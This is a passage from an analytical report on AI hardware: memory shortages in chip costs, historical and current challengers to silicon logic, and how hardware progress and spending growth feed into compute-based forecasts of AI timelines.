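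Processor dies were easier to get. The same four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and personal computers. Dies may become harder to get as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

Memory is also the largest component cost. The four designers' spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs grew from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while the processor die's share stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Memory's share at the end of 2025 could have been as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if every component's cost was at the end of its range that lowers or raises that share the most.

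Memory's share of chip costs has risen partly because designers chose to put more memory on each chip, so the rise alone does not prove a shortage. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, a late Hopper chip. It has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, and at $15 per gigabyte the extra memory costs around $1,500. If Nvidia keeps its usual gross margin of about 75 percent on this memory, the price of the chip rises by about $6,000. TPP measures only arithmetic, so extra memory makes a chip look like worse value even when it helps the chip do more useful work.

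Cheaper transistors would have done little to lower costs or increase supply. Even if the processor die had been free, component costs at the end of 2025 would have fallen by only about 13 percent. A new kind of logic chip that used the same memory and packaging would have faced the same shortages.

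## Past and present challengers to silicon logic

Engineers have tried for decades to replace silicon logic. IBM's superconducting computer and Seymour Cray's gallium arsenide machines were among the best-funded attempts. Both produced fast, working hardware but failed to replace silicon.

### IBM's superconducting computer

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. IBM first tried to compute with superconductors in the 1950s, using the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field from one wire stops another from superconducting. About 100 people were working on it by the end of 1956, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). But IBM could not make the thin insulating films reliably, some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected, and the company gave up in 1965.

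By then Juri Matisoo of IBM had begun work on a better switch, the Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer about 5 nanometres thick. Pairs of electrons tunnel through the layer with no voltage across it until the current passes a threshold, which a small magnetic field can lower. A voltage then appears, and the two states represent 0 and 1. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reports that a junction could switch in under 10 trillionths of a second and used a few microwatts, about a thousandth as much as a semiconductor device. Low power also helped make computers faster, because circuits that give off little heat can sit close together, with shorter wires between them.

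In 1978 Physics Today reported that Matisoo hoped for a 10- to 50-fold improvement in system performance. The machine would complete a basic cycle in a few nanoseconds, compared with 58 for the fastest computer IBM then sold. At its peak the programme employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. The US National Security Agency, which wanted to break Soviet codes faster, paid about a quarter of the cost. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, puts the total at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars over almost twenty years.

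Matisoo compared Josephson chips with silicon as it stood in 1978. Two years later, IBM asked a committee to compare them with the silicon bipolar chips expected over the next 15 years, and the estimated advantage shrank to between three- and sixfold at equal power. Twelve of a task force's 15 members then voted to cancel the programme, but IBM gave a new manager two years to rescue it. A second study was more pessimistic. IBM ended the work in September 1983, when it expected an advantage of only about threefold at launch and less after that.

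The logic itself had worked. A test system ran with a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds, and Gallagher and colleagues write that a pilot production line controlled the thin barriers well enough for manufacture, which critics had thought impossible. However, junctions sometimes failed to reset between cycles, and the risk rose steeply as cycles got shorter. IBM's engineers also never designed a reliable cache, the small, fast memory a processor needs beside it. Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit Josephson memory in 1988, but by then IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon chip that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature. A Japanese government programme reached the same conclusion as IBM when it ended in 1989.

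A Josephson computer would soon have faced a second silicon competitor, because CMOS displaced bipolar chips in IBM's mainframes during the 1990s.

### Gallium arsenide

Electrons travel about five times faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, according to The Scientist's *Gallium Arsenide*. Howard Sachs, who reviewed failed chip technologies in the conference talk *Major Technology Misses of the 80's and 90's* (2008), gives a threefold advantage in mobility, which measures how readily electrons respond to an electric field. He also explains that many companies tried alternatives to CMOS in the 1980s because they mistakenly feared that the wavelength of visible light would stop CMOS from shrinking.

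Supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3. His company spent $358 million on research and development between October 1983 and September 1995, according to Cray Computer Corporation's *Form 10-Q* (1995), filed during its bankruptcy. That sum covers the whole machine and its successor, not just the chips. The company acquired its own chip factory, then lost more time getting acceptable yields from gallium arsenide, which was brittle and unfamiliar (Smith, *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, 1995).

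The Cray-3 reached the market about two years late. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had ordered the first one for $30 million but cancelled the order in December 1991, after the company missed a test deadline. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray* that the laboratory instead chose a similarly priced C-90 from Cray's former company. The C-90 used silicon and was about as fast. Cray Computer never sold a Cray-3, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 1995.

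Cheap CMOS microprocessors had meanwhile changed how supercomputers were built. In October 1995, Microprocessor Report described Intel's plan to combine 9,000 Pentium Pro processors into a $46 million machine that could perform 1.8 trillion operations per second. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section* lists the Cray-3 at 15 billion operations per second and $30 million. Intel's machine would therefore offer nearly 80 times the peak speed per dollar, but only for work that programmers could divide among thousands of processors.

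Sachs gives three reasons for gallium arsenide's failure: it had no complementary transistor, so its circuits used more power than CMOS; its manufacturing was less mature; and CMOS kept improving on schedule, which he considers decisive. Fast bipolar silicon lost to CMOS in the same way. A bipolar processor from the chip designer MIPS ran at 60 megahertz, and by 1991 its cheaper CMOS successor ran at 100.

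Gallium arsenide succeeded in radar and communications, the uses for which the US defence research agency DARPA had valued it, according to Defense Media Network. The technologies that took over computing also matured in other markets first. A technology may need such a market before it can take over computing, but gallium arsenide's history shows that having one isn't enough.

Counting the cryotron, at least three well-funded challengers have failed, compared with two successful changes of substrate since 1940. All three failed while silicon was improving quickly, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if silicon stopped improving.

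### How much a partial gain can save

Several of today's candidates improve one kind of operation, multiplying a list of numbers by a table of numbers (a matrix). Most of the arithmetic in an AI model takes this form. If these operations use a fraction *f* of a system's energy, and a new device performs them with *s* times less energy, then:

overall gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If the operations take 60 percent of a system's energy and become 100 times as efficient, they use only 0.6 percent of the original total. The other 40 percent is unchanged, so the system uses 40.6 percent of its former energy, a 2.46-fold gain. If converting signals for the new device adds 10 percent of the original energy, the gain drops to just under twofold. Even if the operations used no energy and conversion added none, the gain would be only 2.5-fold. For a 100-fold improvement in the operations to produce a tenfold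 overall gain, they would need to have used about 91 percent of the original energy.

Arithmetic's share of energy use may be lower than 60 percent. By Ho and colleagues' figures, it is only about 21 percent for an H100 at 16 bits, so eliminating that energy use would reduce the total by a factor of 1.27. A challenger therefore also has to reduce the energy used to move data, which the more serious designs try to do.

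### Photonic computing

A photonic processor encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light and multiplies them by passing the light through components that dim, split or combine it. Different wavelengths can share one channel without interfering. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the main attraction is that light passes through the matrix passively, so most of the energy goes into converting signals on the way in and out. A 100 × 100 matrix needs about 200 conversions for 10,000 multiplications, and a larger matrix needs fewer conversions per multiplication.

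The conversions are expensive, however. The power of a converter between analog and digital signals follows roughly:

converter power = constant × 2^bits × sampling rate

The laser's power also scales with 2^bits, because finer distinctions require a stronger signal. Going from 4 to 8 bits therefore raises both 16-fold, while the energy of a digital multiplier rises about fourfold. AI models' tolerance for low precision helps, but it helps digital chips too.

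The best-documented recent result is a photonic processor from the American company Lightmatter, described in the 2025 *Nature* paper *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*. It ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, at close to electronic precision for many tasks. Earlier photonic chips had managed only simplified tests. The Lightmatter chip performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, according to DevX's *Photonic chip boosts computing speed, efficiency*. It used a 16-bit number format in which blocks of values share a scale.

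That comes to about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 at 16 bits. The result is thus an advance in accuracy but not in efficiency. The processor is also only partly optical, since it uses light to distribute the inputs while electronics do the weighting and adding, as Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) note in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*.

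Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also simulated three designs that do the multiplication optically. They included the energy used by lasers and converters but assumed ideal optical routing, with 8-bit inputs and outputs and weights equivalent to about 4 bits. The most efficient design, which uses tiny ring-shaped filters, could reach 15 trillion operations per joule. A mesh of adjustable beam splitters could reach 10 trillion, and a grid of light absorbers only 0.4 trillion. Nvidia's Rubin already delivers 7.6 trillion at 8 bits and 15.2 trillion at 4 bits, based on a power rating that includes its memory.

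Some published figures are higher. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) gives 23.7 trillion operations per joule for a design that stores weights in a material whose optical properties persist without power, but that figure is modeled, not measured on a chip. The technology site Live in the Future cites an optical unit that reached 50 trillion and reports that a server from the Oxford company Lumai runs a 70-billion-parameter language model in real time. That would be a test of a whole system, which the field badly needs, but running in real time does not show how much energy the server uses per word. Zhu and colleagues find that published efficiencies span orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers choose different tasks and precisions and do not consistently count lasers, converters and control circuits.

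The size of optical components also creates a memory problem. In the more efficient simulated designs, each weight takes up about 900 square micrometres, so a million weights would need about 9 square centimetres, more than the area of an H100. A chip holding a million weights would have to reload them 70,000 times from ordinary electronic memory to work through a 70-billion-parameter model once. Processing many requests together reduces the number of reloads per request, which fits a finding cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) that optical hardware saves energy chiefly with large models and large batches.

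Manufacturing photonic processors looks more promising. Physics World reports that the photonic and electronic chips in two recent processors were all made with standard CMOS techniques. Small fabrication errors still disturb the phase of the light, and correcting them takes energy.

Light is closer to commercial success as a way of moving data between chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists Lightmatter's optical link, which carries a total of 114 trillion bits per second, as an early product. Nvidia, AMD and Intel have backed Ayar Labs, which makes similar links. These products would make silicon processors more useful rather than replace them.

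### Analog computing in memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device where two wires cross. The inputs arrive as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents along a wire add up, which sums the products. Because the weights stay in place, the chip moves less data. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports an IBM researcher's estimate that the reduction is 90 percent.

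IBM's Hermes chip has 64 such arrays, each with 256 × 256 weights, and achieves 9.76 trillion operations per joule in Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues' comparison. This figure was measured on a complete chip and is more than a quarter higher than Rubin's 8-bit figure. But Hermes's weights are equivalent to about 4 bits, and Rubin is more efficient at 4 bits. Hermes uses an older, 14-nanometre manufacturing process, so a newer version might do better, though its analog parts would not necessarily improve as much as its digital ones.

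Capacity is the bigger obstacle. The 64 arrays hold about 4.2 million weights, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 17,000 chips to keep all its weights in place. If the chips reload their weights instead, they lose much of the advantage. The conductances also drift over time and differ from device to device. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes noise, drift and non-linearity as largely unresolved barriers to large arrays of many newer memory devices.

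Conventional circuits still have to convert the signals and handle the roughly 5 percent of AI computation that isn't matrix arithmetic. A less radical approach puts memory devices in or near ordinary memory arrays. According to SEMI, Micron has reported a 2.5-fold gain in performance per watt from this approach, roughly the same as in the earlier 60 percent example.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses, called spikes, only when their inputs reach a threshold, so inactive parts of the chip use little power. This suits sensors whose input rarely changes, but it suits today's language models less well because they rely mostly on dense matrix arithmetic, which uses nearly every value and would keep most of the chip active.

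Intel's Hala Point, a complete working system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips, has been at Sandia National Laboratories since 2024. The neuron count measures the system's size, not how much useful work it can do. Developers would also have to convert or retrain their models to use spikes. Hala Point changes the chip architecture but still uses ordinary silicon transistors, so chips of this kind would stop getting denser if silicon stopped improving.

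### Superconducting logic today

Later superconducting circuits solved the reset problem that troubled IBM. In single flux quantum logic, a bit is a voltage pulse a few trillionths of a second long, and each junction resets itself. In 2005, an expert panel convened by the National Security Agency judged the technology viable but listed fast memory and input/output among the open technical issues. Gallagher and colleagues wrote in 2012 that fast memory was still unsolved. Each stored bit uses a fixed quantity of magnetic flux, which limits how far engineers can shrink the loop that holds it.

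Cooling also takes back much of the energy saving. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 watts to remove one watt at 4.2 kelvin:

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 = 70

Cooling would therefore reduce a thousandfold advantage at the chip, like the one Hayakawa described, to at most 14-fold, and real refrigerators use several times the ideal amount of energy. In 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute, whose board Pat Gelsinger joined after leaving Intel, set a target of about 25 times the performance per watt of leading AI chips, with cooling included. No measurements of an AI system support that figure yet. The main memory and the links to the outside world would still use conventional electronics.

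### Nanotube and two-dimensional transistors

A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms about a nanometre across. Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulphide are sheets a few atoms thick. In both, the gate controls the current well because every part of the channel is close to the gate. SEMI reports results from Eric Pop of Stanford showing that electrons still move well in such sheets at thicknesses under a nanometre, where silicon performs poorly. Researchers can also make the two complementary kinds of transistor that gallium arsenide lacked.

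Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or two-dimensional materials are the only candidates here that aim to replace silicon transistors one for one. They would keep digital precision, ordinary memory and most software. The most advanced two-dimensional example is a 32-bit processor that researchers at Fudan University reported in 2025. It has about 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors and runs at kilohertz speeds. A nanotube processor built at MIT in 2019 had over 14,000 transistors. Both are complete working processors, but they have about as many transistors as Intel's chips of the 1970s.

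Scaling up requires far better yield. Without spare circuits, a chip works only if all its transistors do. For half of all 5,900-transistor chips to work, no more than about one transistor in 8,500 can fail. For a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, the limit is about one in 115 billion. Spare circuits relax this requirement considerably, but the gap is still very large.

The eventual gain may be modest too. Lightmatter's *A new kind of computer* argues that nanotubes could at most double efficiency, because wires use about half of a processor's energy. Lightmatter sells a rival technology, and its argument assumes the voltage stays the same. Wire energy depends on voltage squared, so lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the wire energy and raise the maximum gain to about fourfold. The 60-millivolt rule applies to ordinary nanotube transistors as well as silicon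 ones, so the voltage can't fall much further.

### Thermodynamic and reversible computing

Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise to compute. Their basic circuit produces a 1 or a 0 with an adjustable probability, and many connected circuits can draw samples from a complicated distribution. Image generators and some other AI models work by sampling. In October 2025 the start-up Extropic published simulations in which its design matched GPU-based models on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. The result applies to small images and to models built around the hardware, and doesn't show that a thermodynamic chip could run a large language model, which would require new training methods and a great deal of memory.

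Reversible computers try to recover the energy that ordinary chips throw away with each switch. Instead of connecting a wire abruptly to the supply, a reversible circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually. The loss is then roughly:

energy lost = capacitance × voltage² × (circuit's natural delay / switching time)

Switching ten times more slowly therefore loses about a tenth as much energy. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of its switching energy. This is evidence about the circuits, but it does not yet show that they can be built into a useful processor.

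The economics are difficult because slower chips do less work. An H100 that cost $30,000 used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Running such a chip at half speed, with half the energy per operation, would save $1,500 of electricity for the same work but require a second $30,000 chip. Reversible computing makes sense if chips become very cheap or if developers can't get more power at any reasonable price. Both approaches use ordinary silicon transistors, so neither removes the need for advanced chip factories.

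### The same questions for every candidate

| Candidate | Precision | Memory | Signal conversion | Software | Yield and volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Each extra bit doubles laser and converter power | Mostly electronic and separate | Optical to electrical and analog to digital | Can run existing models | Existing factories, but sensitive to small errors |
| Analog in memory | About 4-bit weights, with drift | Holds its own weights, but only millions per chip | Analog to digital | Needs correction for noise | Devices vary |
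| Neuromorphic | Digital in the largest systems | Small and close to the neurons | None inside digital chips | Needs spiking models | Ordinary silicon |
| Superconducting | Digital | No dense, fast memory | Between cold and room-temperature circuits | Could run ordinary programs | Small chips, specialised factories |
| Nanotube and two-dimensional | Digital | Can use existing types | None | Largely unchanged | Thousands of transistors so far |
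| Thermodynamic | Random samples | Small so far | Digital interface to the random circuits | Needs new kinds of model | Ordinary silicon |
| Reversible | Digital | Must also recover energy to keep the full gain | Interface with conventional circuits | Could run ordinary programs | Ordinary silicon, with more complex circuits |

Most candidates that factories could make soon still consist largely of silicon transistors. Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials would change the substrate and leave most of the rest of the computer unchanged, but they are among the furthest from volume production. In a 2020 review, Shalf found no obvious replacement for CMOS among the devices demonstrated in laboratories, and concluded that specialised architectures and advanced packaging were the only hardware options for the coming decade. Results since then give little reason to disagree.

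### The silicon they have to beat

In the 2030s, chipmakers plan to move on from nanosheets by stacking the two complementary transistors of a CMOS circuit instead of placing them side by side. Two-dimensional materials may well enter production as an extra layer in a silicon chip, since manufacturers could add them above finished circuits.

Backside power delivery is already in production. Power and signal wires traditionally share the layers above the transistors. Intel now runs the power wires underneath, which leaves more room for signals and reduces voltage loss. This raised an Intel test chip's clock speed by about 6 percent. Better metals also help. According to SEMI, the equipment maker Lam Research offers molybdenum wiring with about half the resistance of tungsten-based wiring.

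These gains are modest, but they reach customers in products that run existing software. Stacking memory directly on logic could save more energy, since fetching a bit from external memory takes about eight times as much energy as sending it across the chip. Chen and colleagues list heat, power delivery, yield and testing as the main obstacles. Rearranging ordinary silicon can also improve efficiency without new transistors. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that keeps its memory next to its arithmetic units, is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image tasks, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

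A challenger's lead shrinks while its developers prepare it for production. If silicon's efficiency keeps rising 40 percent a year, a device that is ten times better than today's chips loses its advantage in about seven years unless it improves too. At 10 percent a year, the same lead would last 24 years. The Josephson programme competed with silicon when it was improving quickly. Silicon might improve more slowly in the 2030s, which would give a challenger a better chance even if the device were no better than its predecessors.

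### The thousandfold goal

*AI+HW 2035* calls for a 1000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years. Its authors include researchers at Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, IBM and several universities. They use the figure to define success and to justify public funding, shared facilities and closer cooperation between hardware and software designers. They don't estimate how likely the improvement is, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the figure as a prediction.

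A 1000-fold gain in ten years requires efficiency to double every year. Hardware that improves 40 percent a year would contribute about 29-fold, leaving a factor of about 35 to come from other sources. Chen and colleagues expect much of it to come from better algorithms, and their preferred measure, "intelligence per joule", counts useful results instead of operations. A model that gives equally good answers with a tenth of the computation would therefore provide a tenfold gain on unchanged chips. A 1000-fold gain from hardware alone would go well beyond Ho and colleagues' central estimate of what CMOS can ever achieve.

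## What hardware transitions mean for AI timelines based on compute

Developers can get a thousand times more training compute without a thousandfold improvement in hardware, because they can also spend more. Better algorithms have much the same effect as more compute. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability usually combine all three inputs:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

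The effect of a hardware transition on AI timelines depends on how fast spending and algorithmic efficiency are growing at the time. Algorithmic efficiency grows when better designs, data and training methods reduce the computation that a model of a given ability needs.

### How timeline models treat hardware

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. The median estimate was 2050.

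According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra modeled each of the three inputs with a logistic curve. Operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years at first and level off by 2100 at a million times the 2020 figure. Spending could rise to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

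Cotra also explained how operations per dollar could rise about 144-fold in the first 20 years or so. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight would come largely from slower progress, because when chip designs stay current for longer, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more chips, charge less for each one and refine production. Prices would therefore keep falling for a while after chip technology stalled. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent alone leaves room for a fourfold price cut.

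A hardware transition can affect this model only through the doubling time and the ceiling. The ceiling is high. At the central estimate of CMOS's limits, a 16-bit operation would be only about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100 even if the chips were free, because they would still use electricity. A millionfold gain would probably need some mixture of lower precision, cheaper power and a new kind of hardware, and the curve doesn't show which.

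In later models, AI can speed up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, Tom Davidson's full takeoff model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Both divide software and hardware research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. Users of *GATE* can also set a limit on hardware efficiency, so it is one of the few models that can represent a stall directly.

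The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, came with a more detailed hardware forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, as chips improved 1.35-fold a year and production rose 1.65-fold. After 2027, a shortage of wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Dean allowed for a slowdown in manufacturing but not for a switch to a different kind of hardware, which is reasonable over three years. A later *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031 extends to 2031 but draws heavily on Dean's, so it is not an independent check.

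The AI Futures model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In the model, compute growth can slow as developers run into limits on chips, investment or energy. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production, and in most of its simulations, most progress comes from software.

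### How the assumptions turned out

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Yearly growth in operations per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.3- to 1.49-fold |
| Cotra, 2020 | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.26- to 1.41-fold | About 3.5- to 6-fold |
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock at end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
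| Dean, April 2025 | OpenAI's compute costs in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Dean, April 2025 | Rubin's 16-bit speed, operations per second | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dean, April 2025 | Largest training run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Largest public estimate is 5 × 10²⁶, for a model released that July |

Cotra considered the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of the model, but it has held up much better than the forecast for algorithms. Cotra expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three years, which gives a three- to sixfold gain over five years. Recent estimates of 3.5-fold growth a year give a gain of more than 500-fold. The comparison is loose, because the recent estimates come from language models and Cotra was forecasting the compute needed for something nobody had built, but the error is far too large for that to explain all of it. Davidson's model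 had a similar problem. It originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with updated figures for compute and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Dean's forecast for the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 was close partly because two errors cancelled. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected it to roughly double in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the stock was nearer 7 million at the end of 2024 and tripled over the next year.

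Dean expected Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200. It is only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, but 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

Dean's largest error may be in the size of training runs. He forecast that the leading company would be training a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, but most of that year's Claude models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of that amount. His forecast of OpenAI's computing power was about right. He expected 1 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI averaged roughly 0.9 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A forecaster can therefore predict the supply of chips well and still misjudge how much compute goes into one model.

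### A thousand times more training compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1000-fold increase takes 4.3 years:

years = ln 1000 / (log growth of spending + log growth of hardware)

The table shows how long it would take with other combinations. Hardware growth means growth in operations per dollar. Its recent rate is 1.49-fold a year, and 2.22-fold a year is double that on a log scale. Spending by the large cloud companies has grown about 1.7-fold a year.

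| Spending on training | Hardware stalls | Hardware grows 1.2-fold | Hardware grows 1.49-fold | Hardware grows 2.22-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 13 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Grows 3.5-fold for three years, then stays flat | Never | 17 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Stays flat | Never | 38 | 17 | 8.7 |

*Years to reach 1000 times today's training compute. The 4.3 uses the rounded fivefold rate, and multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 would give 4.2.*

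While spending grows 3.5-fold a year, changes in the pace of hardware progress have little effect on timelines. A complete stall in hardware progress delays the projected date by 1.2 years, and doubling hardware's log growth rate brings it forward by about 0.9 years. Once spending is flat, all compute growth comes from hardware, so a slowdown in hardware growth from 1.49-fold to 1.2-fold a year moves the date from 17 years away to 38.

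The same is true of a temporary setback. Suppose a transition stops price-performance from improving for four years, about as long as IBM's mainframes took to regain their single-processor speed. Developers would then reach the 1000-fold mark about one year late if spending is growing 3.5-fold a year, and four years late if spending is flat.

The first row understates the damage from a hardware stall in one way, because it sets no limit on spending. If hardware improves on trend, a 1000-fold increase in compute requires spending to rise about 190-fold. If hardware stalls, spending has to rise the full 1000-fold. A developer that now uses $1 billion worth of chips for a training run, and expands only by buying more, would need about $190 billion worth in the first case and $1 trillion worth in the second. If it can raise only $190 billion, it reaches 1000 times today's compute with on-trend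 hardware but only 190 times with stalled hardware.

### What could end the growth in spending

Part of the 3.5-fold rate comes from longer training runs, which are close to their economic limit. Without that contribution, spending growth would be nearer 2.3-fold.

The next limit is the number of chips frontier developers can still take over from other users. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory. The uncertainty is large. DeepMind's 90 percent interval is 1.0 to 2.6 million because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. A year earlier, Anthropic had about 209,000 and OpenAI 384,000.

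Including roughly 650,000 for Elon Musk's company xAI, the five developers had about 6.2 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million then running. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they would be using every AI chip in the world after 3.3 years, in early 2029. Some chips will still go to advertising systems, robotics and smaller AI companies, so the five developers' growth will have to slow before then unless the world's stock grows faster. If spending on training then grows only 1.7-fold a year, a hardware stall would lengthen the time needed for the 1000-fold increase from 7.4 years to 13.

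Total spending has limits too. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of American GDP. If it kept growing 70 percent a year, it would pass 10 percent of today's world output in four to five years. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is some reason to take that possibility seriously.

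Investors may also slow down before they run out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that, because returns are uncertain, they will increase investment perhaps tenfold at a time and wait to see how each increase pays off, rather than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Larger increases mean longer waits, because a developer can rent a few thousand chips within days but needs a year or two for a new data centre and several years for new chip factories. The article's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI would then have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030.

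That slowdown has not shown up so far. The article extrapolated from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends could feasibly continue to 2030, and names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

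If spending on chips stopped growing, compute would still grow at first. A company that buys the same value of chips every year adds to its stock until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive, and it can devote more of that stock to one training run. Both effects run out within a few years, after which growth depends on improvements in hardware.

### Do better algorithms make hardware less important?

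*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale of ability, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. It uses this scale to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is faster than most earlier estimates. If that rate holds and training compute grows fivefold a year, *effective* compute rises 1000-fold in about two years. If hardware stopped improving completely, this would take only three months longer, because hardware accounts for about 12 percent of the combined growth, measured in logarithms.

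Evidence from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. These statements support each other, because if a model reached a given ability with less compute than outsiders thought, its algorithms must have been better than they thought.

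In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov halved an estimate of the hardware used to train the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest Claude models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to test their ideas. The main question is therefore whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing.

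*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. In the model, algorithms improve only through experiments, experiments need compute, and new ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of an AI's time horizon is also proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

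At the rates in the 1000-fold example, this gives hardware much more influence. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If hardware had stalled while spending kept growing, the doubling time would have been about nine months. If spending had stayed flat while hardware improved 1.49-fold a year, it would have been 29 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. They project that an AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Slower hardware improvement would lengthen these delays.

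They also checked one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose roughly in line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. This supports the assumed link between training compute and ability, but doesn't test the more contestable assumption that compute is the only thing limiting research on algorithms.

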